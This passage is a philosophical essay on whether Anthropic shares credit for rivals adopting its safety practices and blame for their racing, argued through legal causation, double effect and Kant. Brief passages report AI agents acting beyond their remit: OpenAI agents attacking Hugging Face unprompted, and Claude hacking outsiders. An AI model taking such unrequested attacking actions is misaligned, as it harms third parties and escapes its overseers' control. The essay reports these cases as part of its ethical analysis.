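Distillation is awkward for the defence too. Anthropic knows that it happens and goes on selling access to Claude, which looks like providing an opportunity that others commonly exploit. But since Anthropic tries to prevent the copying, it is more like a driver who locks the car and then parks it in a bad neighbourhood. Whether that is careless depends on how bad the neighbourhood is and how good the lock is. The exceptions end up preserving some of the credit and some of the blame, depending on how each response came about. (How far it matters that Anthropic wanted only the good responses is a question about intention, which the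 principle doesn't settle.)

The philosopher Joel Feinberg preferred a different test, which du Bois-Pedain adopts. On this test, the more expectable a reaction is, the less it breaks the connection with whatever prompted it, whether or not the reaction was voluntary. A reaction can be expectable because it is the sort of thing people do, or because whoever prompted it had special knowledge of how this person would behave. Amodei expects rivals to copy practices that win recruits and to speed up when Anthropic is ahead, so on Feinberg's test he can't easily deny responsibility for either reaction.

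Feinberg also thought it mattered how much it took to provoke the reaction. Du Bois-Pedain illustrates this with *Wallace*, in which a woman poured acid over her former lover as he slept. He survived with terrible injuries, and after his doctors ruled out any improvement he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it was legal. He made the decision carefully and without pressure from anyone. The jury convicted the woman of causing grievous bodily harm but not of murder. Du Bois-Pedain argues that his choice did not break the connection between her attack and his death, because he had clung to life while he had any hope and only something as extreme as the attack could have led him to choose death.

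This part of the test might favour Anthropic. If OpenAI was always eager to race, a small push was enough, and its own character explains most of its haste. If a reluctant company adopted a safety test only after losing one recruit after another, the pressure explains most of the improvement. But it is just as possible that a company had been planning the safety test for a year and had no intention of hurrying until Claude overtook it.

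### Why another person's choice should matter

Sanford Kadish, an American scholar of criminal law, spent much of his career explaining why the law treats intervening people differently from intervening events. In *Reckless Complicity* (1997), he describes a father who lends his car keys to his daredevil son, knowing the boy has never learned to drive. The son kills someone. Most people think the father deserves less punishment than the son, and Kadish asks why.

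The son might have driven carefully, so a death was less likely when the father handed over the keys than once the son began to drive recklessly. But Kadish doesn't think this difference in probability explains our reaction, because we don't make the same allowance when natural events, rather than a person's choice, come between the act and the death. He imagines a driver who takes a car with bald tyres and bad brakes over a mountain road in winter. The car kills a hitchhiker, but only because it happened to rain, the rain froze, and the hitchhiker was standing on the shoulder. The need for each of these conditions made the death less likely beforehand, but nobody thinks any better of the driver because of that.

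So Kadish concludes that people are moved by the fact that the harm came about through another person. He traces this to a picture of the world in which "human actions cause, they are not caused". He doesn't find this picture convincing "on a rational level" and calls its origin "a bit mysterious". He suspects it is a product of evolution, somewhat like the urge for retribution, though he admits this is speculation. Bazargan-Forward has the same doubt and, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, calls the idea "an intuition in search of a foundation".

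Someone can accept that free actions have no outside causes and still deny that a rival's free choice screens off a developer's responsibility. In *Jimmy Doyle on human agency* (2005), a Crooked Timber blog discussion of whether Tony Blair bore any blame for the London bombings, Chris Bertram explains Doyle's view that we are responsible for more than we cause. Someone who tempts, incites or predictably enrages another person may share responsibility for what that person does, although only the other person caused it. On that view, Anthropic could share responsibility for OpenAI's hurrying without having caused it.

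Honoré gives a more attractive reason for the principle in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. A student who passes an exam may have needed help from parents, teachers, and perhaps a doctor and a grant-giver. If everyone whose help was necessary had an equal claim to the result, the success would not belong to the student in particular. Honoré thinks people would lose part of their sense of who they are if they couldn't regard some successes and failures as their own. The principle prevents this by attributing only a limited range of results to each person.

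### Responsibility as a pie

Honoré worries that people would have to share their successes, as though any credit a teacher deserves must come from the student's share. Other philosophers think this misunderstands responsibility. Alex Kaiserman calls the mistake the "pie fallacy", the assumption that each result comes with a fixed amount of responsibility, so that more for one person means less for the others.

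Kaiserman gives the example of two assassins who shoot someone at the same moment, when either shot alone would have been fatal. Neither assassin is less responsible than if he had fired by himself, so they aren't splitting a fixed amount of blame. Similarly, OpenAI's managers might be fully to blame for cutting a safety test short, but we couldn't tell just from that how much blame Anthropic deserves.

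Another example shows why people are tempted to excuse the earlier person. A man plants a bomb and lights the fuse, which fizzles out, and then another enemy of the victim relights it. The bomber seems less responsible for the death than if his own flame had reached the bomb. But he seems less responsible to about the same degree if lightning relights the fuse, and lightning can't be blamed. Kaiserman concludes that the bomber is less responsible because what he did wasn't enough to bring about the death, not because the person who relit the fuse is guilty. An entrant's useful defence is therefore to show how little its conduct contributed, since its rival's bad behaviour doesn't reduce its own responsibility.

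Michael Zimmerman had argued similarly in "Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility" (1985) that intervening agents have no special significance for assigning responsibility. He tentatively suggested that they seem special because other people's behaviour is often hard to foresee and control. Kaiserman rejects that explanation, since the bomber foresaw the death. If Zimmerman's explanation is right, though, a rival's free choice is a weak excuse for a company whose strategy depends on predicting what its rivals will do.

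### Full blame for someone else's act

Blomberg (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for Another's Free Intentional Action*, goes further and argues that a person can be fully to blame for what someone else freely does. In his main example, Mouzone has murdered Omar's lover, but Omar believes the death was an accident. Stringer knows about the murder and wants Mouzone dead, so he tells Omar the truth, expecting him to take revenge. Omar freely decides to kill Mouzone. Blomberg compares this with a case in which Stringer shoots Mouzone himself.

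When Stringer fires a gun, he directly controls only his finger. We still hold him responsible for the death because he intended and foresaw that moving his finger would lead to it in roughly the way it did. When Stringer talks to Omar, he directly controls only his lips and tongue, but he again intends and foresees that moving them will lead to the death in roughly the way it does. Blomberg sees no morally relevant difference between the two cases. If Stringer can be responsible for a death that results from his bullet, he can also be responsible for one that results from what Omar does, even though Omar is fully to blame too.

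Some philosophers object that nobody can cause a free act. Blomberg replies that people do this all the time, as when they ask a stranger for directions and so cause the stranger to give them. He also observes that most people would blame Stringer if he had lied to Omar, and that Stringer could predict Omar's reaction to the truth just as well as his reaction to a lie. A legal rule that lets Stringer off for telling the truth may still be sensible, since courts can't easily find out what he foresaw, but it doesn't settle what he deserves morally.

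Blomberg assumes that people can be responsible for results as well as for what they try to do, which Khoury, for one, denies. His argument also depends heavily on Stringer wanting the killing, whereas Anthropic doesn't want OpenAI to be reckless. In the draft of *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, Blomberg allows that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another person's wrongdoing can plausibly be responsible for it, but with less than full blame. He sets praise aside, but if his reasoning also applies to it, Anthropic has a fairly good claim to credit for the safety practices it set out to spread, because it intended and foresaw them much as Stringer intended and foresaw the killing.

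Bazargan-Forward's cases are closer to the situation of AI companies because nobody in them wants the harm. In one, a woman lends her car to a friend who she knows will use it in an illegal street race, and the friend hits a pedestrian. Bazargan-Forward thinks the lender is at least somewhat responsible if lending the car made the race significantly more likely, the injury would not have happened otherwise, and she knew this or was in a position to know. The lender's responsibility does not reduce the driver's.

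An upstream person usually adds less risk than a downstream one, because the downstream person might still decide not to act. Suppose an entrant's presence makes a rival 20 percentage points more likely to skip a safety test, and skipping it adds 10 points to the chance of an accident. The entrant then adds 2 points of risk, while a rival that skips the test adds 10. This difference counts somewhat in the entrant's favor, but not much if the entrant has the same effect on five rivals independently, because it then adds nearly 10 points in all. Bazargan-Forward notes that the upstream act can sometimes be riskier.

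His own main claim is that the downstream person commits an additional wrong. Suppose a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer, and a vandal drives it off and wrecks some property. The owners can demand compensation from the worker. The vandal has therefore wronged the worker as well as the owners, by using the worker's mistake for a purpose he rejects and making him answerable for the result. A developer that distils Claude against Anthropic's wishes seems to do something similar to Anthropic. The comparison is weaker for a developer that merely hurries to catch up, because it doesn't use anything of Anthropic's. Either way, the argument adds to the rival's blame without reducing the entrant's. It also assumes that the upstream person did something wrong, and Anthropic would deny that it did.

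### Whether the principle covers good results

Anthropic could still reject all these arguments and insist that a rival's free choice cuts off Anthropic's responsibility for the result. It would then have to ask whether such a choice also cuts off its credit when the result is good.

In Hart and Honoré's general account, a later voluntary act can cut off credit as well as blame, because it limits which events count as consequences of an earlier act, and those events can be good or bad. Their rule for criminal cases mentions harm, as one would expect of a rule about crime. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, explains that Hart and Honoré based the legal principles on distinctions people draw in ordinary causal judgments. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds that experiments support the two main distinctions, which concern abnormal events and human choices. People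 also make causal judgments about good outcomes, so there is no obvious reason to limit principles based on those judgments to harm.

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Honoré defends the limit for "achievements or failures", using a student's success as his example. He also remarks that moralists and historians, unlike lawyers, assess people's responsibility for good outcomes too. If Anthropic relies on Honoré, then OpenAI's better safety tests are specially OpenAI's achievement, and Anthropic is like the teacher, who can be proud of having taught well. But Amodei claims that Anthropic lowers the risk from other companies' models, which is more like a teacher claiming the student's exam results as their own.

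The other authors mostly write about blame. Kadish discusses crimes, but the view he describes, that human actions have no causes outside the person, applies equally to a donation and a theft. Bazargan-Forward says he hasn't considered how an intervening agent affects praise. Blomberg's examples are all wrongs, but he defines responsibility as the relation that would make someone a fitting target of blame if the act were bad or of praise if it were good. None of them gives an entrant a reason to think that a rival's choice cuts off the entrant's blame but not its credit.

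### A version for harm only

An entrant could propose such a version anyway and draw a decent argument for it from Kadish's discussion of why the law is so reluctant to punish people for crimes they didn't intend to assist. People need to be able to go about their lawful business without constantly worrying about what others might do in response. Kadish connects this with an individualist ethic, according to which the wrongs others might commit shouldn't restrict anyone's freedom to act within the law.

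Blame threatens that freedom in a way credit doesn't, because it brings demands to stop, pay compensation or accept punishment. Imagine a good hospital that wants to open in a town where the existing hospital is likely to respond by cutting its nursing staff. If the founders had to answer for every such response, they might never open, and patients would be worse off. Getting credit if the existing hospital improved instead wouldn't stop them from opening. So a rule that blocked blame for rivals' responses but allowed credit would protect people's freedom while encouraging them to set a good example. This seems to be the best defence of the restriction, and it gives a principled reason to treat credit and blame differently.

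Kadish himself shows why it may not go far enough. The law already punishes people who recklessly cause harm directly, and this doesn't stop ordinary life. He thinks the law could also punish people who recklessly help others do harm without disrupting ordinary life any further, provided it defined recklessness strictly. The person would have to be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregard it, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. A car-hire firm wouldn't be liable just because it knew that some customer might conceivably commit arson. Kadish doesn't recommend such a law, but his reason is that he thinks America already overuses criminal punishment, not that the law would restrict ordinary business too much.

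Anthropic is aware of the acceleration, since its own risk assessment lists it. Anthropic and its critics disagree about whether the risk is justifiable. That dispute is about benefits and harms, and the principle was meant to make it unnecessary.

The argument from freedom also supports less than the entrant wants. It gives us a reason not to punish or restrain people for what others do, but it doesn't show that they played no part. Zarkesh isn't seeking a legal penalty, so a rule designed to protect people from one doesn't address his point.

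### From a hurried launch to a disaster

So far the result in question has been the rival's choice to hurry. Most people who worry about such haste are more worried that it might lead to a catastrophe, which no company would choose.

OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. In a purely hypothetical version of this case, OpenAI was running the agents with fewer safeguards because it was trying to keep up with Anthropic. Running them that way would have been OpenAI's free decision, but the attack would not have been, since nobody at OpenAI planned it. The wording of the voluntary intervention principle determines whether it covers the attack as well as the decision.

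In his encyclopedia entry, Honoré describes a later intervention that cuts off responsibility as one "designed to bring it about", where "it" is the outcome. OpenAI's decision wasn't designed to bring about an attack, so it wouldn't cut off the entrant's responsibility for its earlier contribution. An abnormal action can also cut off responsibility, according to Honoré, but hurrying to match a competitor isn't very abnormal. The wording is also bad for an entrant when a rival adopts a new safety test to make its models safer. That choice is designed to bring about the improvement, so the entrant would lose the credit for the improvement but remain answerable for its part in the disaster. Oddly, the entrant would keep more of the credit if the rival had adopted the test only to impress recruits, because the extra safety would then be a side effect.

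The rule for criminal cases is more favorable to the entrant, because it also applies when a later person recklessly risks the harm. A developer that knows its product could be catastrophic and cuts back on testing to win a race might well fit that description. But it seems backwards that an entrant would have no responsibility for a disaster if it had hurried a reckless rival into it, yet might share responsibility if it had hurried a rival that took reasonable care and had an accident anyway, because the rule wouldn't apply to the careful rival.

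English judges in *Kennedy (No 2)* used another wording, also from Hart and Honoré, which requires the later person to intend to "exploit the situation created by the first". It is hard to say whether a company responding to competition is exploiting a situation in this sense. A developer that distils Claude surely is, but one that only fears falling behind might say it is suffering from the situation.

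The principle applies most clearly where a criminal uses a hastily released model to hurt people, since that person acts freely and intends the harm. But if the criminal's choice relieves the entrant of responsibility, it may also relieve the rival that released the model. Hart and Honoré could avoid this by saying that the rival provided an opportunity that criminals are known to exploit. The same exception might also apply to the entrant if it knew that its entry would lead rivals to release such models sooner.

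### The first Claude

Amodei has treated rivals' reactions as something Anthropic should take into account. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in 2025, the host asked him for examples to answer a cynic who thought Anthropic's mission was just marketing. Among his examples, he said that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and that the delay had real commercial consequences.

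He gave two reasons. Anthropic wasn't sure how safe the model was, and it wasn't sure it wanted to be the company to "kick off a race". The first reason concerns Anthropic's own conduct, but in the second, the harm Anthropic was trying to avoid consisted of other companies freely deciding to hurry.

A dinner host who stops pouring wine for a guest because the guest has a car outside deserves some credit. But it would be odd for the host to accept that credit and then, after serving wine freely at a later party, say that a guest's decision to drive home is entirely the guest's affair. If the guest's choice cut off the host's responsibility, the host would deserve neither credit for the first party nor blame for the second.

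Amodei could reply that a decent person avoids giving others an occasion to do wrong, even when the wrong would be wholly theirs. On this view, which is coherent, the delay was considerate, and Anthropic can take credit for it without implying that it would have been to blame for a race. But if Anthropic deserves credit for giving weight to how rivals would react, it would deserve criticism for giving their reaction too little weight in a later launch. Rivals choose freely in both cases, so their freedom can't make their reaction irrelevant only in the second.

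In the same answer, Amodei said that Anthropic was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous. Other companies followed within a few months, and he said that Anthropic's leadership on such issues has often *caused* them to follow. On Hart and Honoré's principle, Anthropic caused this only if it persuaded them. Amodei counted rivals' free choices both as a harm that Anthropic had tried to avoid and as a benefit it had brought about.

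A better reply than saying a rival's free choice screens off Anthropic's responsibility is that Anthropic didn't start the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT while Claude was still waiting for release, and joining a race already under way may add much less to it than starting one. If so, Anthropic's effect on its rivals was smaller, but Anthropic is still responsible for whatever that effect turns out to be.

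## Effects the developer intends and effects it only foresees

An entrant can admit that it influenced OpenAI's safety tests and launch dates and still ask people to judge the two effects differently, because it wanted the better tests but only expected the earlier launches and would have preferred to avoid them. People usually care about this difference. A dentist who pulls a rotten tooth knows it will hurt, but people don't judge her as they would someone who enjoys causing pain.

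A defender of Anthropic can add that a rival copying one of its safety practices is doing what Anthropic recommends, while a rival that skips a test is ignoring its advice and doing something wrong. This is probably the best case for giving an entrant full credit for its rivals' caution and little or no blame for their haste.

### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect holds that causing a harm as a foreseen side effect can be permissible even when causing the same harm on purpose would be wrong. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* traces the idea back at least to the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, in a passage about killing in self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* summarises later versions as giving special permission to cause a grave harm incidentally while pursuing a good end, but generally forbidding people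 to cause it as a means to that end, a ban that is absolute in traditional Catholic teaching.

The usual illustration is a pair of wartime pilots, which The Information Philosopher credits to the philosopher Michael Bratman. The Terror Bomber kills children at a school to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The Strategic Bomber destroys a weapons factory, knowing the blast will kill the children in the school next door. The same number of children die in both cases, but the doctrine can justify only the Strategic Bomber.

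It doesn't justify him automatically. RRM Academy's *The Principle of Double Effect in Ethics* gives five conditions that an act typically has to meet:

- The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
- The agent intends only the good effect.
- The bad effect doesn't cause the good one.
- The reason for allowing the bad effect is serious enough in proportion to it.
- The agent has no less troubling way to achieve the good effect.

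### Whether Anthropic meets the conditions

Selling a well-tested AI model looks neutral at worst. Someone who thinks it is wrong for anyone to join the race would disagree, and on their view the doctrine would not help Anthropic.

Anthropic does fairly well on intention. Bratman points out that if moving some troops would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, the Terror Bomber, who intends to kill the children, has a reason not to move them, while the Strategic Bomber, who only foresees their deaths, does not. We can similarly ask whether Anthropic would have a reason to object if something stopped OpenAI from hurrying. On Amodei's account of the strategy it wouldn't, since the best possible result would be a rival that copied Anthropic's safeguards and took its time. His conduct partly supports this. The legislation he proposed in November includes speed limits meant to prevent full recursive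 self-improvement, and these would bind Anthropic's rivals as well as Anthropic.

Investment is a harder case. When Claude shows that a new ability is profitable, more money flows into AI, and some of it pays for Anthropic's own computers. Anthropic needs investors to be excited about Anthropic and not about its competitors, but it would be difficult to produce the first kind of excitement without the second. (Ordinary people may draw the line elsewhere in any case, since the philosopher Joshua Knobe found them readier to call a side effect intentional when it was harmful.)

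The rule against using a bad effect to bring about a good one is easier to meet. The Evangelization Station's *Principle of Double Effect*, a pamphlet that reprints an entry from the 1967 *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, applies the rule to an attack on noncombatants meant to break the enemy's morale. The attack is wrong even if it ends the war. A developer would break the same rule if it goaded a rival into a reckless launch in the hope that an accident would scare legislators into passing a safety law. Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to slow down, but learning from an accident doesn't break the rule unless the developer was counting on the accident.

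The doctrine of double effect also requires the foreseen harm to be proportionate to the intended good. The Strategic Bomber may be able to justify the children's deaths if the factory is vital to the war, but not if it contributes little. To apply this condition to Anthropic, we need a rough estimate of how much danger its rivals' haste adds and how much their better practices remove, and an entrant's good intentions can't replace that estimate.

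Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The doctrine requires a stronger commitment, because Anthropic's presence could make safe AI less likely without making it impossible, and the harm would then already outweigh the good.

The last condition may be the hardest for Anthropic to meet. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a company leading the race lowers the risk of a catastrophe by 3 percentage points by improving its rivals' practices and raises it by 2 points by hurrying them, for a net reduction of 1 point. Suppose also that a company slightly behind the leader would lower the risk by 2 points and raise it by only half a point, for a net reduction of 1.5 points. The leader could then hardly say that it had no less harmful way to make AI safer. So Amodei needs to show that the extra influence from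 leading reduces the risk by more than the extra haste increases it.

Some philosophers think even these conditions are too easy to meet. Michael Walzer, writing about war, argues that soldiers who foresee civilian deaths must try to reduce them and accept some extra risk to themselves in doing so. If he is right, what an entrant has given up to avoid hurrying its rivals matters a good deal.

### Calvin's nine items and Amodei's answer

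Amodei gave his fullest account of what Anthropic has given up in an argument on the social network X in October 2026. The argument began with a leaked AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reprints the reply to critics by Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino agreed that the draft needed work, particularly where it overrode state laws. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote on 19 October that this answer still didn't address the central issue. He wanted to know what sort of company Anthropic was and listed nine things it had done that troubled him. Amodei replied two days later.

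Four items on Calvin's list, which Mowshowitz reproduces, concern the race itself. Anthropic has set up a team to design its own chips and has signed deals for $500 billion worth of computing power. Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks, and the company uses huge amounts of computing power to speed up AI research. Amodei answered that all four were ordinary business and predated his call to slow down.

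Calvin objected that the third version of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy drops the company's promises to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't give enough assurance about the risks. He also objected that Anthropic was the first company to supplement such a policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which he thinks doesn't bind the company when it uses a model internally. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

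Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the remaining three better, and he took responsibility for them:

- a letter to Congress, which Anthropic later walked back, that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, and played down the possibility of misaligned goals;
- the comment "you can't do safety from second place", which Anthropic made after the White House announced an accord on superintelligence;
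- the draft bill.

Anthropic said or proposed all three. Amodei took responsibility for none of the four items most likely to make a rival hurry. The comment about second place comes closest, because it signals to every other company that a responsible developer has to lead. But Amodei seems to regret the wording more than the idea. In the same reply, he wrote that much of what Calvin criticised follows from the race to the top, which he thinks depends heavily on being at the frontier.

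Amodei then gave his own list of decisions that had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”*, also counts nine of these. The most striking decision concerns Mythos, a class of models that Anthropic first had in February 2026. Anthropic let only a small group of partners working on cyber defence use them until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. This is plausible, because by October Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, could nearly match Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The company had therefore held its models back for about half the time it took a competitor to almost catch up.

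The other eight are:

- its support for SB 53, a California AI safety law, of which it had wanted a stronger version;
- filters against biological weapons so strict that, Amodei says, rivals use them as a selling point against Claude;
- an essay on AI policy;
- a clash with the US Department of War;
- support for export controls;
- a refusal to sell to companies controlled from China;
- detailed safety reports;
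- a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Mowshowitz accepts that these came at substantial cost, though he thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic's hand.

The list is good evidence that Anthropic will lose money for safety, but weaker evidence that it tries to avoid hurrying its rivals, which Walzer's demand would require here. Export controls and the refusal to sell to Chinese companies may slow developers in China, and a law like SB 53 may restrain everyone a little. The biological filters, the reports and the gift of stock have no obvious effect on anyone's speed. Even the Mythos delay was mainly about hackers, and a competitor that hears about a powerful model it can't buy may hurry just as much as one that can buy it. The delay of the first Claude, which Amodei described to the Council on Foreign Relations, fits Walzer's demand better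 because it was partly meant to avoid starting a race.

### Whether the haste comes with the lead

Amodei's answer to Calvin also makes it harder to call the acceleration a side effect. He treats chips, computing power and AI research as part of competing at the frontier, so leading the race is his chosen means. Dubach writes in *Two Anthropics* that this approach has turned Anthropic, which set out to raise its rivals' standards, into the most aggressive developer at the frontier and the one most likely to build the dangerous technology it warns about.

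Some harms are too closely tied to the means for anyone to call them side effects. Philippa Foot, who brought double effect into modern moral philosophy, imagined a group of cavers with dynamite, trapped by a fat man stuck in the cave's mouth. It would be absurd for them to say they intend only to blow him to pieces and merely foresee his death.

Anthropic's lead is less closely tied to its rivals' haste than the dynamite is to the fat man's death, since OpenAI could fall behind and still keep its schedule, but the fat man can't survive the blast. Still, the lead puts pressure on rivals, and that pressure can cause haste. Amodei's market-like forces work only if his rivals lose something they want, such as researchers or customers, until they change, so he intends that loss. He hopes they will respond by becoming more careful, but a company under pressure looks for any response that will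 relieve it, which may be to hurry.

A teacher offers a scholarship to whoever does best in the final exam. One pupil studies every evening and another cheats. The teacher wanted her pupils to study and told them not to cheat, so most people would give her some credit for the studying and wouldn't blame her for the cheating. But suppose half the class cheated last year and she sets the same exam in the same way. She still doesn't want anyone to cheat, but that doesn't excuse her much now, because she could have hired an invigilator.

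How much this applies to Anthropic depends on what kind of pressure it creates. When a researcher turns down OpenAI because it lacks some safety practice, OpenAI can't win that person back by launching its next model a month earlier, so it faces fairly specific pressure to adopt the practice. A customer who leaves because Claude is better at programming gives OpenAI a reason to build a better model sooner, and a new safety policy won't bring that customer back.

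So rivals copy Anthropic and speed up in response to competition, but often to different parts of it. This supports the defence in cases where Anthropic has aimed its influence at a particular practice. But the parts are hard to separate, since many researchers choose Anthropic both because its models are the best and because they admire its policies.

### Acting on Anthropic's advice and acting against it

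The claim that careful rivals follow Anthropic's reasons while reckless ones ignore them has a similar weakness. You can give a commuter a good reason to take the train by telling her that the road is blocked or by blocking it yourself. But if you blocked it, you can't say that you merely advised her.

Anthropic gives its rivals reasons to act both by advising them and by changing their circumstances. When a rival reads a paper on how to prevent misuse and adopts the method because it works, it accepts a reason Anthropic has offered. If the method later prevents an attack, Anthropic has about as good a claim to some of the credit as anyone who gives sound advice. When a rival adopts a practice only because it keeps losing recruits, it is responding to a change in its circumstances and may still think the practice is pointless. Anthropic's lead also changes the rival's circumstances, whatever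 Amodei advises. In September Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models, but a competitor might reasonably have paid more attention to Anthropic's $500 billion in computing deals.

Sincerely urging others to be careful is better than encouraging them to take risks, and Anthropic has called for laws that would restrain itself as well as its rivals. But giving such advice is a much better excuse for people whose only influence is what they say than it is for Anthropic.

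In the early 1880s, the Salvation Army held marches in the English seaside town of Weston-super-Mare, knowing that a hostile mob called the Skeleton Army was likely to attack. Magistrates ordered the Salvation Army's leaders to keep the peace, but in *Beatty v Gillbanks* (1882) a higher court overturned the order because the marchers were acting lawfully and their opponents had caused the disorder. If the marches had won converts, the Salvation Army could have taken credit for them without accepting blame for the disorder.

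This may be the best comparison for Anthropic because the decision has a good reason behind it. If a mob's reaction could make a lawful march wrong, the most violent people in town would decide who could march. Similarly, if reckless companies' reactions made it wrong for a careful one to compete, the most reckless company could keep careful ones out by threatening to behave badly.

But the comparison has limits. The Skeleton Army mostly endangered the marchers and people nearby, while a reckless AI company may endanger everyone. The marchers' preaching could also work without the mob feeling any pressure. And the courts don't protect every speaker whose opponents riot. Twenty years later, in *Wise v Dunning*, they upheld an order against a Protestant preacher in Liverpool. Like the marchers, he hadn't rioted, but he had done a good deal to bring a riot about by going out of his way to insult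 Catholics.

### When the rival is in the wrong

A defender can still say that the rival that cuts corners is doing wrong, and that people are entitled to expect others to behave properly. A driver with a green light may assume that cross traffic will stop, and if a lorry runs the red light and hits her, the lorry driver is to blame. But she can no longer assume this once she has seen that the lorry isn't slowing down. Amodei has warned for years that commercial competition tempts companies into a race to the bottom, so he can hardly say that he expected all of them to behave properly.

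Amodei says that the activities in Calvin's first four items, such as designing chips, buying computing power and using AI to speed up research, are ordinary business. If so, they are ordinary business for OpenAI and Google too. A rival that responds to Anthropic by doing more of them has done nothing wrong, so there is no wrongdoer to blame for the extra speed. Amodei could say that these activities are acceptable only for a company with good enough safeguards. Then a careless rival would be doing wrong, but Anthropic would have to show that its own safeguards are good enough, and calling its spending ordinary wouldn't show that.

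A rival's clear wrongdoing doesn't always excuse whoever prompted it. Criminal law faces this problem when someone provokes an attack and then claims self-defence. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, denies the defence to someone who provoked the violence in the same encounter in order to kill or seriously injure the attacker. Most states also deny it to people who intended less serious harm.

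In *Provocateurs*, the legal philosopher Ferzan (2013) discusses the film *Death Wish*, in which Charles Bronson's character pretends to be an easy victim so that muggers will attack him and he can fight back. The muggers are plainly in the wrong. Ferzan argues that Bronson's character isn't justified either, because he has become a vigilante, taking over the role of the state. On her view, whether a provocateur is justified depends on whether the later acts he sets in motion are justified.

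Anthropic differs from Bronson because it doesn't want its rivals to be reckless. A careful company may look better when a competitor has an accident, but nothing in Calvin's list or Amodei's reply suggests that Anthropic pushes OpenAI to move faster in the hope of causing one. The Model Penal Code's rule requires a purpose, so it wouldn't apply to Anthropic.

If we extend Ferzan's point about later acts to what other people do in response, a provocation is harder to justify when it leads others to act unjustifiably. The wrongness of a rival's haste then counts against the entrant, rather than taking blame away from it as the defender hoped. It is worse to prompt someone to skip a safety test than to prompt them to work late.

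Provoking a wrongful response can be justified. People who march against a brutal government may know that the police will attack them, but few of us would tell them to stay home if the cause is serious and the danger isn't out of proportion to it. The marchers are justified by the importance of what they are doing and the lack of a safer way to do it, which are two of the conditions of double effect.

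The law of self-defence also bears on the excuse that a developer has to build quickly because its rivals are. If the rivals are moving fast partly in response to the developer, the developer is a little like someone who starts a fight and then says he had to defend himself against a danger that may well be real but that he helped to create.

### Less blame or none

Good intentions nearly always make some difference to blame. Anthropic deserves much less than a company that wanted its rivals to be reckless. It is harder to say how much less, because the law treats foresight differently depending on how likely the person thought the harm was. Under the Model Penal Code, someone who kills knowingly is guilty of murder, just like someone who kills on purpose, but someone who only knew there was a serious risk of death is usually guilty of a lesser crime.

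Anthropic knows about some of these effects and only risks others. By his own account, Amodei knows about the haste. He doesn't know that it will lead to a catastrophe, and thinks it probably won't if companies make the right choices. If one did occur, a critic could fairly say, at most, that Anthropic took a risk with other people's lives. Whether taking that risk was wrong depends on whether it was proportionate and whether Anthropic could have done as much good in a less troubling way.

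If the answers favour Anthropic, it was justified in competing and deserves no blame for its rivals' haste, although it might still owe something to the people that haste harmed. If they don't, its intentions reduce the blame without removing it. Either way, it deserves some credit for the practices it set out to spread. But Anthropic would be wrong to think that sincerely wanting careful rivals settles whether it is to blame for hurried ones, and this mistake becomes harder to excuse each year as the company learns more about how its rivals respond.

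## Whether it matters that joining the race was right or wrong

A company's responsibility for what its rivals do might also depend on whether it was right to compete with them. If joining the race was admirable, perhaps Anthropic can take credit for the good that followed, while the companies that caused the harm take the blame for it. If joining was wrong, perhaps Anthropic has to answer for the harm and can't claim the good. Both views separate credit from blame without relying on a rival's free choice.

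### Kant's rule about results

Immanuel Kant gives an exact version of this idea in *Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals*. In his view, someone who does more than duty requires earns merit, someone who does exactly what it requires has only done what they owed, and someone who does less is at fault. He imputes the good results of a meritorious act and the bad results of a wrongful one to the person who acted, meaning he counts those results as theirs when judging them. When people do only what they owe, he imputes neither the good results nor the bad.

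Hartman's *Kant Does Not Deny Resultant Moral Luck* draws examples from students' notes on Kant's lectures. If a borrower repays a loan when it is due and the lender makes a fortune with the money, the borrower gets no credit for the fortune. A borrower who pays early, when nobody could have demanded it, does get credit. If a borrower pays late and the lender goes bankrupt as a result, Kant imputes the bankruptcy to the borrower.

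In another of Kant's examples, a master orders his servant to tell a caller that he isn't at home. The servant does so, and the master slips away and commits a serious crime that a guard sent to arrest him would have prevented. Kant thinks the servant is guilty too, although the master chose to commit the crime and the servant probably didn't know what he was planning. So Kant wouldn't excuse Anthropic just because OpenAI made the final decision. He would ask whether Anthropic itself had done anything wrong.

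Applied to joining the race, the rule gives these verdicts:

- If joining went beyond duty, the entrant gets credit for its rivals' better practices and no blame for their haste.
- If the entrant had a duty to join, it gets neither.
- If joining was wrong, it gets blame for the haste and no credit for the better practices.

Under Kant's rule, the entrant gets credit without blame only if joining was meritorious, not merely permissible. Kant recognises acts that duty neither commands nor forbids, which presumably include starting most businesses. His rule doesn't mention the results of such acts, but the acts don't go beyond duty, so they can't earn credit as meritorious ones do.

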